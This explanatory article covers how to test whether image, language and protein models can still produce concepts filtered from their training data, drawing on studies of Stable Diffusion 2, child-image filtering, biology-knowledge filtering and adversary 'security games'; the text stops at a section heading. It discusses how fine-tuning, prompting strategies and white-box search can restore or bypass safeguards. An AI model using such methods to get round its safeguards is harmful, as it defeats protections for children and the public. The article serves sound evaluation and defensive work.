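# Testing whether a generative model can still produce a concept filtered from its training data

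## What filtering removes and why the trained model must be tested

Concept filtering means removing examples that show or discuss a chosen concept from a generative model's training data before training. Stability AI filtered pornography from the training data for its image generator Stable Diffusion 2. Several language model developers filter harmful text, and the developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open excluded large sets of viral sequences. Developers reason that a model cannot produce what it never learned.

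A model trained on filtered data may still have some ability to produce the unwanted concept, called its residual capability. Measuring this ability requires testing the trained model, because inspecting the dataset will not show how large it is.

Developers rarely publish such tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that some leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Ana-Maria Creţu, a computer scientist at the German research center CISPA, made a similar complaint about image generators to Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. She said that many companies publicly support child-safety recommendations without disclosing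 which measures they have deployed or how well those measures work.

### How the models learn

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Stable Diffusion, a family of such models that anyone can download, has three parts, including a text encoder and an autoencoder. The text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents its meaning. One half of the autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and the other half expands a latent back into an image. In Stable Diffusion 2, the latent is one-eighth the image's width and height and has four numbers at each point, compared with three color values for each pixel of the image, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels therefore shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

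The third part, the denoising network, generates the image in latent form. To train it, a developer takes an image with its caption, compresses the image to a latent z, and mixes in random noise ε, in an amount that depends on a step number t. The network receives the noisy latent z_t, the step number and the embedded caption c, and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(z_t, c, t). Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimize the average squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖² over the dataset. To make a new picture, the software starts from a latent of pure noise and removes the estimated noise a little at a time. The decoder then turns the clean latent into pixels. After training on enough pictures with "dog" in the caption, the network can turn noise into a picture of a dog when given a prompt for one.

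An image filter changes which pairs of image and caption enter that average, and usually nothing else, because training all three parts from scratch is expensive. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice as training only the denoising network and reusing a text encoder and an autoencoder already trained on other data.

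Language models learn from text alone. The developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains a network to predict each token from the ones before it. The measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Predicting the next word of a virology paper requires some knowledge of virology, so the network learns facts and skills as it trains. Developers call this long first phase pretraining. Protein language models apply the same idea to the chains of amino acids that make up proteins, with each amino acid written as a letter. For the ESM-2 family of protein models, the developer instead hides some letters of a sequence and trains the network to predict them from the letters on both sides.

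### Filtering, refusal training and unlearning

Creţu and her colleagues describe concept filtering as subtracting images from a dataset. Let D be the dataset, C′ the set of concepts to filter, and D_C′ the images in D that depict any of those concepts. The developer trains the model on D \ D_C′. This assumes the developer can identify perfectly what each image depicts, but with billions of images, software has to make that decision.

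The filtered concept can differ from the unwanted concept. A developer who wants a model that cannot make sexual images of children (the unwanted concept) might filter out all images of children (the filtered concept), because deleting only the illegal images would leave a model that can draw both children and sexual acts. A filter this broad also removes harmless images. Researchers therefore separate the forget domain, which the model is meant to lose, from the retain domain, which it is meant to keep, and measure performance on both.

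Developers can apply two other safeguards, refusal training and unlearning, to a model that already has the capability. Both usually rely on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Refusal training trains the model to decline certain requests but leaves most of the underlying ability in place. Unlearning tries to remove the ability itself by altering the model's parameters.

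*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) describes an unlearning method for image models. Image generators commonly strengthen a picture's match to the prompt by running the denoising network twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerating the difference between the two noise estimates. The method reverses the sign of that difference. Gandikota's group kept a frozen copy of the model and fine-tuned a second copy toward the target ε(z_t, t) − η[ε(z_t, c, t) − ε(z_t, t)], where ε is the frozen copy's noise estimate, c is the name of the concept and η sets the strength of the reversal. The fine-tuned copy then steers away from the concept when a prompt would otherwise lead toward it. The method needs only the concept's name and no new images. It is weaker at erasing whole classes of object. The group found that the edited model sometimes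 lost only a distinctive feature, such as the crosses on churches, and still drew the rest.

Such repairs have a poor record in language models. O'Brien and colleagues found in a review of earlier work that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid existing safeguards. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude more generally that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. This is the main argument for filtering, which tries to stop the capability from forming.

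One argument against filtering is that a developer must decide what to remove before training starts, and fixing a problem found later means training again. Gandikota and colleagues report that training the filtered version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 GPU-hours. Another is that a model may need some knowledge of a subject to recognize and refuse a bad request about it. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic queries.

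How much filtering and testing matter depends on who can access the model's parameters. People use a closed-weight model only through its provider's service, so the provider can monitor requests, block outputs and close accounts. The provider also usually controls fine-tuning, although some sell it as a service. Anyone can download and change the parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. The first Stable Diffusion came with a checker that blanked out sexual images, but users could turn it off because the code was public. They can't turn off dataset filtering in the same way, which explains much of its appeal to people who release open models.

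### The case of Stable Diffusion 2

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained from scratch on a filtered part of LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned web images. A classifier scored each image for how likely it was to be unsafe, and the company set the cutoff at 0.1, which it called conservative. The company wrote in the model card that the filtering was meant "to partially mitigate" the adult, violent and sexual content in the collection.

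Some users protested the loss of nudity. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, replied that anyone who wanted sexual content could fine-tune the model to restore it. He added that no critic had been able to explain why it would make sense to publish a model that contained both sexual content and images of children.

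The following spring, Gandikota and colleagues tested the filter's effect. They took 4,703 prompts from a public benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, made one image per prompt, and ran an automatic nudity detector on the images. The older Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts. Version 2.0 produced 417, or roughly one for every eleven prompts. The detector gave too many false alarms for male genitalia, so the group checked that category by hand and found that 2.0 had reduced it by 60%. Many of the prompts did not mention nudity, so the count is weak evidence of what someone trying to get such images could have obtained.

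Later studies reached the same conclusion on weaker evidence, because they tested version 2.1, which had trained on images that the original filter excluded. Stability AI released that version in December 2022 after loosening the filter. According to a copy of the model card, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.1 base*, the company continued training the 2.0 model with the cutoff raised from 0.1 to 0.98, which excludes only images that the classifier scored as almost certainly unsafe.

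In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran 1,334 prompts ten times each on several versions of Stable Diffusion. An automatic checker flagged 20.9% of the images from version 1.5 as unsafe and 14.4% of those from 2.1, a drop they attribute to the filter. Version 2.1 still produced nude figures for some prompts about art. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) also reports nudity from 2.1 and concludes that simple dataset filtering is insufficient. That may be right, but 2.1 is poor evidence for it because its developer trained it further under a much looser filter.

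The 2.0 count is better evidence, but versions 1.4 and 2.0 differ in their text encoders as well as their data, so the counts don't show how much of the drop from 796 to 417 came from the filter. They also don't show where the remaining 417 images came from.

A model may still produce a filtered concept for several reasons. A filter has a miss rate, the share of examples of the concept that it fails to detect, and in a collection of billions of images even a low miss rate leaves many examples in the data. The model can also combine concepts that remained in the data into an image of something no training image showed. Components the developer took from elsewhere, such as the text encoder, can carry over what they learned from unfiltered data. A user can also supply the concept after training, either by fine-tuning the model on it or by putting the missing information in the prompt.

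### Four studies with an unfiltered twin

To measure the filter's effect, researchers need to compare the filtered model with a second model trained in the same way on data that still includes the concept. Stability AI did not publish such a model. Four research groups have since trained their own, at sizes they could afford, and most of the available evidence on residual capability comes from their work.

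Stability AI had removed the sexual images and kept the images of children. Creţu and colleagues examined the other half of Mostaque's argument, removing the images of children instead, in a study that appeared in December 2025 and later at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The child-safety organization Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human recommend removing images of children from datasets that contain adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Before the study, nobody had assessed whether removing these images would prevent a model from producing abuse images.

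The group counted any depiction of a person under 18 as a depiction of a child, including drawings and images showing only part of a body. They trained models with the Stable Diffusion 1 architecture on two public datasets: CC3M, with 2.3 million varied web images and cleaned-up captions, and LAION-Face, with 34.3 million images containing human faces and largely unedited web captions. Their filter combined a model that answers questions about images with a keyword search of the captions, and it removed about 27% of each dataset. Each filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart had the same starting parameters, order of training data and random noise. The group trained only the denoising network from scratch and reused Stable Diffusion 1's text encoder and autoencoder.

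Making the unwanted images would have been a crime, so the group asked human raters to look for a harmless substitute, children wearing glasses. To imitate a perfect filter, they also used the already trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training had ended, so no picture of it could have been in the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published the first large study of this kind on language models in August 2025. Their forget domain was biology knowledge harmless enough to test openly but close enough to biological weapons to stand in for dangerous knowledge. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, drawing the last 50 billion from a mix with more instructional and specialist text.

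The researchers built two filters. The strong one removed every document that contained enough terms from a list of suspect words, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in the final one. The weak filter was identical in the main phase, but in the final phase it removed only the suspect documents that a trained classifier also classified as unsafe, 4.96% of the total. The filtered models trained for slightly more than one pass over their smaller datasets so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The researchers also applied circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, to compare preventing a capability with suppressing it afterwards.

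Rathi and Radford (2026) asked whether a filter should remove whole documents or single tokens. They were motivated partly by GPT-2, an early language model that could produce basic French even though the only French in its training data was a few scraps within English documents. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents misses such scraps unless it is strict enough to remove a lot of harmless text too.

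The researchers could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they chose medicine as the domain to remove and tried to preserve biology, a closely related field. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For some models, they removed medical documents from the training data. For others, they filtered individual tokens, either letting the model read medical tokens as context without training it to predict them, or replacing those tokens with a blank marker. They measured prediction error on medical, biological and unrelated papers, and also tested the largest models on medical exam questions and ordinary health queries.

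*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent of the four papers. Protein language models are usually open-weight, and they are small enough for many people to modify. An earlier group had fine-tuned Evo 2 on the viral genomes filtered from its training data and improved some of its abilities, but they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much the filter had reduced those abilities.

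Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2 models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on roughly 315 billion tokens. They used four nested filters. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms, and the next removed only viral proteins. The two narrower filters removed proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) and from viruses that infect humans. There is no 3-billion-parameter model for either of these two. Viral proteins were the forget domain, and all other proteins were the retain domain. The group tested the models on filling in hidden amino acids, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds. They then fine-tuned some of the filtered models on the sequences they had removed.

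## Stating a removal claim that can be tested

In each of those four studies, the researchers defined the concept and how they would recognize it in a model's output in advance. Developers' public statements about filtering are much less precise, and an outsider could not test many of them as written.

### What developers and regulators say about filtering

Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* describes one part of the company's safety work as "eliminating harmful content from our training data". Taken literally, this would require a filter that misses nothing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, words its claim more carefully, writing on its Alignment Science Blog that it used a classifier to find and remove "potentially harmful information" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Both statements describe the training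 data, not what the trained model can do.

Developers have become only slightly more open about their tests since O'Brien and colleagues remarked on the missing details in 2025. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, has since published some test results. The company writes in its model card, *FLUX.2 dev*, that it filtered pretraining data for several categories of "not safe for work" images and for known child sexual abuse material. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the tests, for which it asked an outside firm, Cinder, to try to obtain abuse images of children and sexual images of people made without their consent. The evaluations used nearly 4,000 prompts, and human labelers classified the outputs. The company reports that its five FLUX.2 models had over ten times fewer vulnerabilities than other popular open-weight models.

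These results don't show what the filter achieved. The company credits later fine-tuning with cutting vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. Those versions had already been pretrained on filtered data, so most of the weaknesses Cinder found in them were there despite the filter. The filter may have prevented many others, but measuring that would require an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The company also acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning.

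Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison on a smaller scale in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same image model on datasets of 100,000 to 8 million images that differed only in their share of unsafe images, from 0 to 9.6%. Friedrich is affiliated with Black Forest Labs, but the company's announcement contains no such comparison for FLUX.2.

European rules have made little more public. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a European Commission form. Developers need to describe only in general terms how they removed illegal content, and they can withhold trade secrets. In its form for FLUX 3, *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Black Forest Labs says it follows applicable laws and best practices through "preprocessing, deduplication and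 filtering", and refers readers to a separate policy. The form contains no miss rate and no test of the trained model.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, sets stricter terms for developers who sign it. Its safety chapter covers only models that pose "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm, and lists data filtering first among its example safeguards. Signatories must choose safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (prompts written to get around safeguards), given how they plan to release the model. They must also describe each safeguard's limitations and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a "fully elicited" model.

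For refusal training, a developer can make that comparison with the version of the model from before the training. Filtering leaves no such earlier version, so the developer would have to train a second model on unfiltered data. Signatories send their reports to the EU's AI Office, so outsiders may never see the details. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

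Under the child-safety principles announced by Thorn (2024), companies promise to clean their training data and to stress-test their models "within the bounds of law." Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reports that leading companies had filtered multiple datasets, but it relies partly on the companies' own figures, which Thorn did not verify. It calls for independent evaluation and warns that general filters for adult content can miss signs specific to abuse material.

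The UK AI Security Institute explains in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that creating such images is illegal even for testing, so most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". This makes it more important for developers to state exactly what they tested and what they infer from the result.

### Defining the concept and choosing a judge

Creţu and colleagues define a concept c by a property P_c and a labeling function L_c that returns "true" for any image depicting something with that property. For "child", the property is being under 18. Drawings and sculptures of children count because a model could learn a child's shape from a sculpture and the look of skin from photographs, then combine them.

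Without a definition this precise, "filtered" can describe very different datasets. Stability AI could truthfully have said that it had filtered out unsafe images for both Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, even though the two cutoffs were very different.

The developer needs separate definitions of the concept it filters out and the concept the model should be unable to produce. A filter for *known* abuse images, such as the one Black Forest Labs describes, can find only images that someone has already identified, so it could work perfectly and still not stop a model from making new ones. Creţu and colleagues filtered out images of children rather than images of sexually explicit conduct because "child" is the narrower and less ambiguous concept. Removing all images of people would be safer still. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier image model whose developers did this and then could not prompt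 it to draw anyone, but such a model is far less useful than a general image generator.

Someone must then judge the outputs. Black Forest Labs told its labelers to consider, among other things, whether a person in an image was undressed and still identifiable from the prompt, the input images or general knowledge. This criterion is more precise than "harmful content", but two labelers who know different faces could disagree about the same picture. A developer should state how many people judged each image, what they knew, and how it settled disagreements.

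The judge may also need to record more than whether the concept is present. In Creţu and colleagues' notation, L can return several labels, such as age, style and realism, and the adversary succeeds only if they match a chosen list l̄. Children in images from their filtered models looked at least six years older than those in images from the unfiltered ones, so a filter that fails when the only label is "child" may still make it harder to obtain an image of a young child.

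With language models, the scoring method can make a model appear to have knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues tested biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions. Random guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The group therefore made two stricter versions. The first dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. The second used 1,076 questions and had the model rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance when rating answers separately, but somewhat better when they could compare the choices. A developer who reported only one of these scores would mislead readers about what the filter had removed.

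### The adversary's access

A claim also depends on what the person trying to obtain the concept can do. Creţu and colleagues express this as a security game, a device from cryptography in which an adversary tries to win against a system's developer. The adversary chooses a method T for adapting the model M, such as fine-tuning, and a prompting strategy (P, Z), which is a probability distribution over prompts and over the random noise from which each image starts. One round has four steps:

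1. Adapt the model to obtain M′ = T(M).
2. Draw a prompt p and noise z from (P, Z).
3. Generate an image x = M′(p, z).
4. Label the image. The adversary wins if L(x) = l̄.

A user who can only send prompts to a closed-weight model chooses P freely but must accept ordinary random noise and leave the model unchanged, so T is the identity function. If the provider sells fine-tuning, the user can also choose among the methods on offer and supply the data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose P, T and the noise.

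The game also applies to language models if z stands for the randomness in choosing each token. For these models, the developer should also state whether the adversary can put documents into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine, since either can supply information that the filter removed.

### Setting a budget

Let r be the probability that the adversary wins one round. The probability of losing n independent rounds is (1 − r)^n, so the probability of winning at least once is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The query budget, Q, is the smallest n that brings this probability to a chosen level α. Solving for n gives

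n ≥ ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r).

At α = 95% and a small r, this budget is close to 3/r. The table shows the budget at several success rates and how long it would take on one machine, assuming each image takes 5 seconds to make and label.

| Success rate per image | Query budget at 95% | Time at 5 seconds an image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 25 seconds |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.4 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 minutes |
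| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4.2 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 173 days |

A budget applies only to a particular prompting strategy. Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced 417 nude images from 4,703 prompts, a rate of 8.9%. At that rate, someone drawing prompts at random from the collection would need 33 images for a 95% chance of at least one nude image, while someone using only the most productive prompts would need fewer. The formula also assumes that r stays the same across attempts, but people learn from failed attempts and change their wording.

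To decide whether a budget is large enough, Creţu and colleagues propose the condition

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max.

Here t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ is the time needed to generate and label one image, and t_max is how long the developer wants the adversary to fail. The researchers suggest a long t_max, such as 20 years, which is about 631 million seconds. For someone who only sends prompts, t₁ is zero, so at 5 seconds an image the query budget must reach about 126 million. That corresponds to a success rate of about 2.4 in 100 million. For their stand-in concept, children wearing glasses, they measured a budget of at most 12, or one minute at the same speed.

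Computing time is a better unit than calendar time, because an adversary can use many machines at once. Generating the 126 million images would take one GPU twenty years, but a thousand GPUs would finish in about a week. Either way, the total is about 175,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than the 150,000 that Gandikota and colleagues reported for training the filtered version of Stable Diffusion. An adversary with that much computing power could instead train a new model on unfiltered data, so there is little point in requiring a filter to withstand more.

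The condition also leaves out the time spent devising a strategy. For a skilled person this may be the largest part of the effort, but once someone publishes a prompt that works, everyone else can reuse it with almost no effort. A developer should therefore test with the best strategies already in circulation.

With these parts in place, a developer of a closed-weight model could claim, for example, "A person who can only send prompts, using any of the strategies we list, must generate at least 100,000 images to have a 95% chance of getting one that two of three trained raters label as showing the concept." An outsider could test that claim and potentially disprove it.

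### Claims in order of strength

Claims of removal differ mainly in how much they allow the adversary to do.

| Claim | What the adversary may do | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent under ordinary prompts | Ask for the concept, or something near it, in everyday words | Such requests produce the concept |
| Absent within a query budget | Use any of the stated prompting strategies | One strategy succeeds with fewer generations |
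| Absent under white-box search without new data | Inspect and alter the model's internals, without adding examples of the concept | A search finds the concept within a stated amount of computing |
| As costly to restore as to train afresh | Fine-tune the model on any data, including the concept itself | A cheaper method brings the model up to its unfiltered twin |

If the labeling rule and compute limits stay the same, each claim in the table includes the ones above it. A developer who has evidence only for ordinary prompts should say so and not write that the model "cannot" produce the concept. Stable Diffusion 2.0 fails even the claim about ordinary prompts, because it still produced nudity in tests by Gandikota and colleagues, and many of their prompts did not mention nudity.

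Cinder's tests of FLUX.2 could support a claim about a query budget. The testers tried direct requests, disguised wording and attempts to assemble a forbidden image from permitted parts. But Black Forest Labs published each model's violation rate only relative to that of the worst model tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. Readers can rank the models but can't work out r or the query budget for any of them.

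O'Brien and colleagues came close to testing white-box search without new data. They searched for changes to a model's internal activity that would make it answer 32 biology questions correctly, then tested whether the same changes helped with other questions. The changes were surprisingly effective when the filtered models chose among visible answers, but not when they rated each answer separately. The researchers suspect the models had picked up general tricks for multiple-choice questions. The 32 answered questions are a small amount of new data, so a strict test would have to exclude them.

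Restoring the concept is the hardest route for a filter to block. Creţu and colleagues say that developers of open-weight models should aim for adaptation to take about as much effort as training from scratch, while developers of closed-weight models should aim for an attack to require a very large query budget. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered language models on about 305 million tokens of the removed subject matter, and biology scores stayed low. This attack was longer than any they found in comparable studies, but it used less than 0.06% as many tokens as training each model. The result supports a claim of resistance up to that amount of fine-tuning, which takes far less effort than training from scratch.

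### Knowledge and propensity

A model may fail to produce something because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it has little tendency to do so. Filtering should be better at removing knowledge than at removing a tendency. A model that has never read about a particular laboratory technique can't easily reconstruct it from ordinary prose. But toxic writing needs little specialist information. A model trained only on polite text still learns the grammar, most of the vocabulary and what people find hurtful, and a user can supply the tone with a few examples.

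If this is right, missing knowledge should stay missing until someone supplies it, while a suppressed ability may return after training on something unrelated. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models and models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for nonexperts but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, so they could still read, reason about and discuss the subject. The models treated with circuit breaking often failed even with the abstract in the prompt.

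The group then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the removed subject. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, while the filtered models' biology scores did not improve. Both results fit the distinction. Circuit breaking had suppressed something the model still knew, and unrelated training weakened the suppression. The filtered models had much less to recover. Even with 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt, they still scored below the unfiltered model.

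These experiments support only the part of the explanation that concerns knowledge. To test the rest, researchers could train two language models that differ only in whether toxic text was filtered from their training data, then give both a few toxic examples in the prompt. If the filtered model immediately matched the other in producing toxic text, the filter had mainly changed its tendency to do so. If it needed extensive fine-tuning to match the other, the filter had removed an ability.

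The distinction is less clear for images, because drawing something takes both information about how it looks and a tendency to draw it when asked. Testers can still look for signs of suppression, as Cinder's labelers did by recording whether a model ignored the request, cropped the picture or obscured the forbidden part. A model that hides exactly the forbidden part probably has some representation of it. A developer who sees this in a filtered model should claim only that the model avoids the concept, and attribute the avoidance to later fine-tuning unless a comparison shows otherwise.

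### Why no test proves inability

Developers in many industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An AI developer can base one on inability, arguing that the model could not cause the harm even if someone tried to make it do so and no other safeguards were in place. The developer works out which tasks a person would need the model to perform to cause the harm, tests the model on those tasks or on safe substitutes, and shows that it fails. The developer must also show that the testers tried hard enough for the failures to be evidence of inability.

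Filtering gives an additional reason to believe that a model cannot produce a concept, which is that the model never saw the material. This reason is weaker if the filter missed examples or if the model can combine what remains to produce the concept. An inability argument must also cover the whole system. The filtered language models lacked certain facts but could use them when the prompt supplied them, so an argument about the model alone may fail once a company connects it to a search engine. Signatories of the EU Code recognize that their assessments should cover other software that a model may foreseeably be built into.

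In the security game, complete inability means that no adaptation method or prompting strategy ever wins, so a single success disproves it. Creţu and colleagues point out that nobody can currently prove inability, because the theory of what image models can do is too immature. Testers can't establish it by trying every input either. Stable Diffusion 2 starts each 512 by 512 pixel image from 16,384 random numbers, and even if each number could take only two values, a single prompt would have 2^16,384 possible starting points. A long run of failures can put an upper bound on r for the strategy the testers used, but it can't show that r is zero, and it gives no bound for a strategy nobody tried.

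The EU Code deals with this partly through a safety margin. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for the possibility that their testers missed some of the model's capabilities, and that capabilities will improve after the test. They must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For a filtered model, those conditions include a cheaper method of fine-tuning, a new search tool, or further training on different data, so any claim about Stable Diffusion 2.0 would have needed new tests for version 2.1.

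## Estimating how much of the concept the filter missed

How well filtering supports an inability argument depends on how many examples of the concept the filter missed. The developer can estimate this number by labeling a small sample of the data by hand. An exact count would require a perfect detector, which the developer would already have used as the filter.

### The audit

The audit has four steps:

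1. Draw a random sample from the dataset as it stood before filtering.
2. Ask at least two people to label each example, following the written definition of the concept.
3. Run the filter on the same sample. The share of the concept's examples that it flags is the true positive rate, and one minus that rate is the miss rate. The share of all other examples that it flags is the false positive rate.
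4. Scale the result up to the whole dataset:

examples left ≈ N × p × m

Here N is the number of examples in the dataset, p is the prevalence (the share that show the concept), and m is the miss rate.

Creţu and colleagues made this estimate for both of their datasets. For CC3M they used a sample that some of them had already labeled. In *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025), Kireev, Creţu and colleagues present 10,000 CC3M images of people, 1,675 of which show a child. The labelers disagreed about 63 images, and leaving those out gives a prevalence of 16.9% among images of people. An estimated 41.9% of CC3M's images contain people, and the filter detected 93.9% of the children in the sample. The number left is therefore

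2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800.

The group describes this as a minimum because the calculation assumes that no child appears in the other 58.1% of the images.

For LAION-Face, two of the researchers labeled 2,000 images themselves. They found 237 with a child and 1,748 without, and disagreed about 15. The same filter detected 87.3% of the children, which leaves

34,325,695 × 0.119 × 0.127 ≈ 519,000.

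By these estimates, children still appeared in about 0.6% of the images left in CC3M after filtering and 2.1% of those left in LAION-Face. The filter's miss rate was twice as high on LAION-Face as on CC3M, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured on one dataset holds for another. LAION-Face's unedited captions may explain part of the difference. Kireev and his colleagues warn that any detector that uses captions will do worse on noisy ones.

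### Detectors and their costs

Creţu and colleagues chose this filter after testing more than 20 detectors. Some estimated the age of every face in an image, or of every face and body, and flagged the image if the youngest person seemed to be under 18. Others asked LLaVA-7B, a model that can interpret images, a question about the image. The caption-based detectors either searched for words from a list or asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 whether the caption suggested a child. They also combined detectors, flagging an image if either one did. The table shows the detector with the highest true positive rate for each kind of input.

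| Dataset | Input | Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 58.8% | 5.9% | 7.3 |
| CC3M | Image | LLaVA-7B | 87.9% | 10.9% | 0.16 |
| CC3M | Both | LLaVA-7B and word list | 93.9% | 35.0% | 0.17 |
| LAION-Face | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% | 7.0 |
| LAION-Face | Image | Amazon Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% | 0.52 |
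| LAION-Face | Both | Amazon Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% | 7.5 |

Combining detectors lowers the miss rate because an image of a child gets through only if both detectors miss it, but it also combines their false alarms. The best detector on CC3M flagged 35% of the images that showed people but no child. Its word search also matched parts of words, so a search for "brat" would flag a caption containing "celebration". The filter removed 27.2% of CC3M, or about 617,000 images. By the group's estimates, only about 151,000 of those showed a child, so roughly three in four were false alarms.

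The choice of test sample can also inflate a published detection rate. Another group reported that question-answering models could detect up to 99.0% of children. Creţu and colleagues point out that this group did not count drawings as children and tested only images whose captions contained certain words related to children. On a random sample that included drawings and partial views of bodies, LLaVA-7B detected 87.9% of the children.

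The best detector was too slow and expensive to run on every image in LAION-Face. It would have cost an estimated $23,400 and taken 11,920 days, largely because DeepSeek limits how fast customers can send requests. The group instead used the CC3M filter, which took eight GPUs nine days. This lowered the detection rate from 92.4% to 87.3% and left about 209,000 more images of children in the dataset.

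Commercial datasets are much larger. The researchers calculate that the CC3M filter would take about 10 years on a single GPU to label LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. That is nearly 90,000 GPU-hours, more than half the number used to train the filtered Stable Diffusion. If images of children were as common in LAION-2B-en as in CC3M, and the filter missed the same share of them, about 10 million would remain.

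### How uncertain the miss rate is

The LAION-Face miss rate comes from only 237 images of children, 30 of which the filter missed. Another random sample would have given a somewhat different number. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, and the Wilson interval is a common choice for proportions. If the filter missed a share m̂ of n labeled examples, the interval runs between

[m̂ + z²/2n ± z√(m̂(1 − m̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

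where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 30 misses out of 237, it runs from 9.0% to 17.5%. The prevalence is uncertain too, but the auditor can deal with both at once, because p × m is simply the share of all labeled images that show a child and escaped the filter. That share was 30 out of 1,985. Its interval, multiplied by the size of the dataset, gives between about 364,000 and 738,000 images left.

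The larger CC3M sample gives a narrower interval. With about 102 misses out of 1,675, the miss rate lies between 5.0% and 7.3%, or roughly 8,100 to 11,800 images. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many labels.

These intervals account for sampling error but not for labeling errors, and the filter may be more likely to misclassify the images that people find hard to label. If all 15 disputed images in the LAION-Face sample showed children and the filter missed every one, the estimate would rise to about 772,000.

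Another possible error comes from the detector's own training. LLaVA-7B had trained on 595,000 CC3M images, including 1,983 of the 10,000 in the labeled sample, and might have done better on images it had already seen. Creţu and colleagues repeated the test without those images and found that detection rates changed by no more than two or three percentage points. Because the filter catches nearly everything, even a three-point drop would raise the number of missed images from 9,800 to about 14,600.

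The group also used the same labeled images to pick the filter and to measure its miss rate. Chance probably explains a little of the chosen detector's lead over the other 19, so its true miss rate may be slightly higher than measured. An auditor can avoid this bias by choosing the filter on one sample and measuring its miss rate on another.

Even a filter that misses nothing in the sample may leave many examples in the dataset. If the filter had caught all 237 children, the highest miss rate m consistent with that result at 95% confidence would be 1.26%, found by solving (1 − m)^237 = 0.05. At that rate, about 51,000 images would remain in LAION-Face.

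### When the concept is rare or illegal

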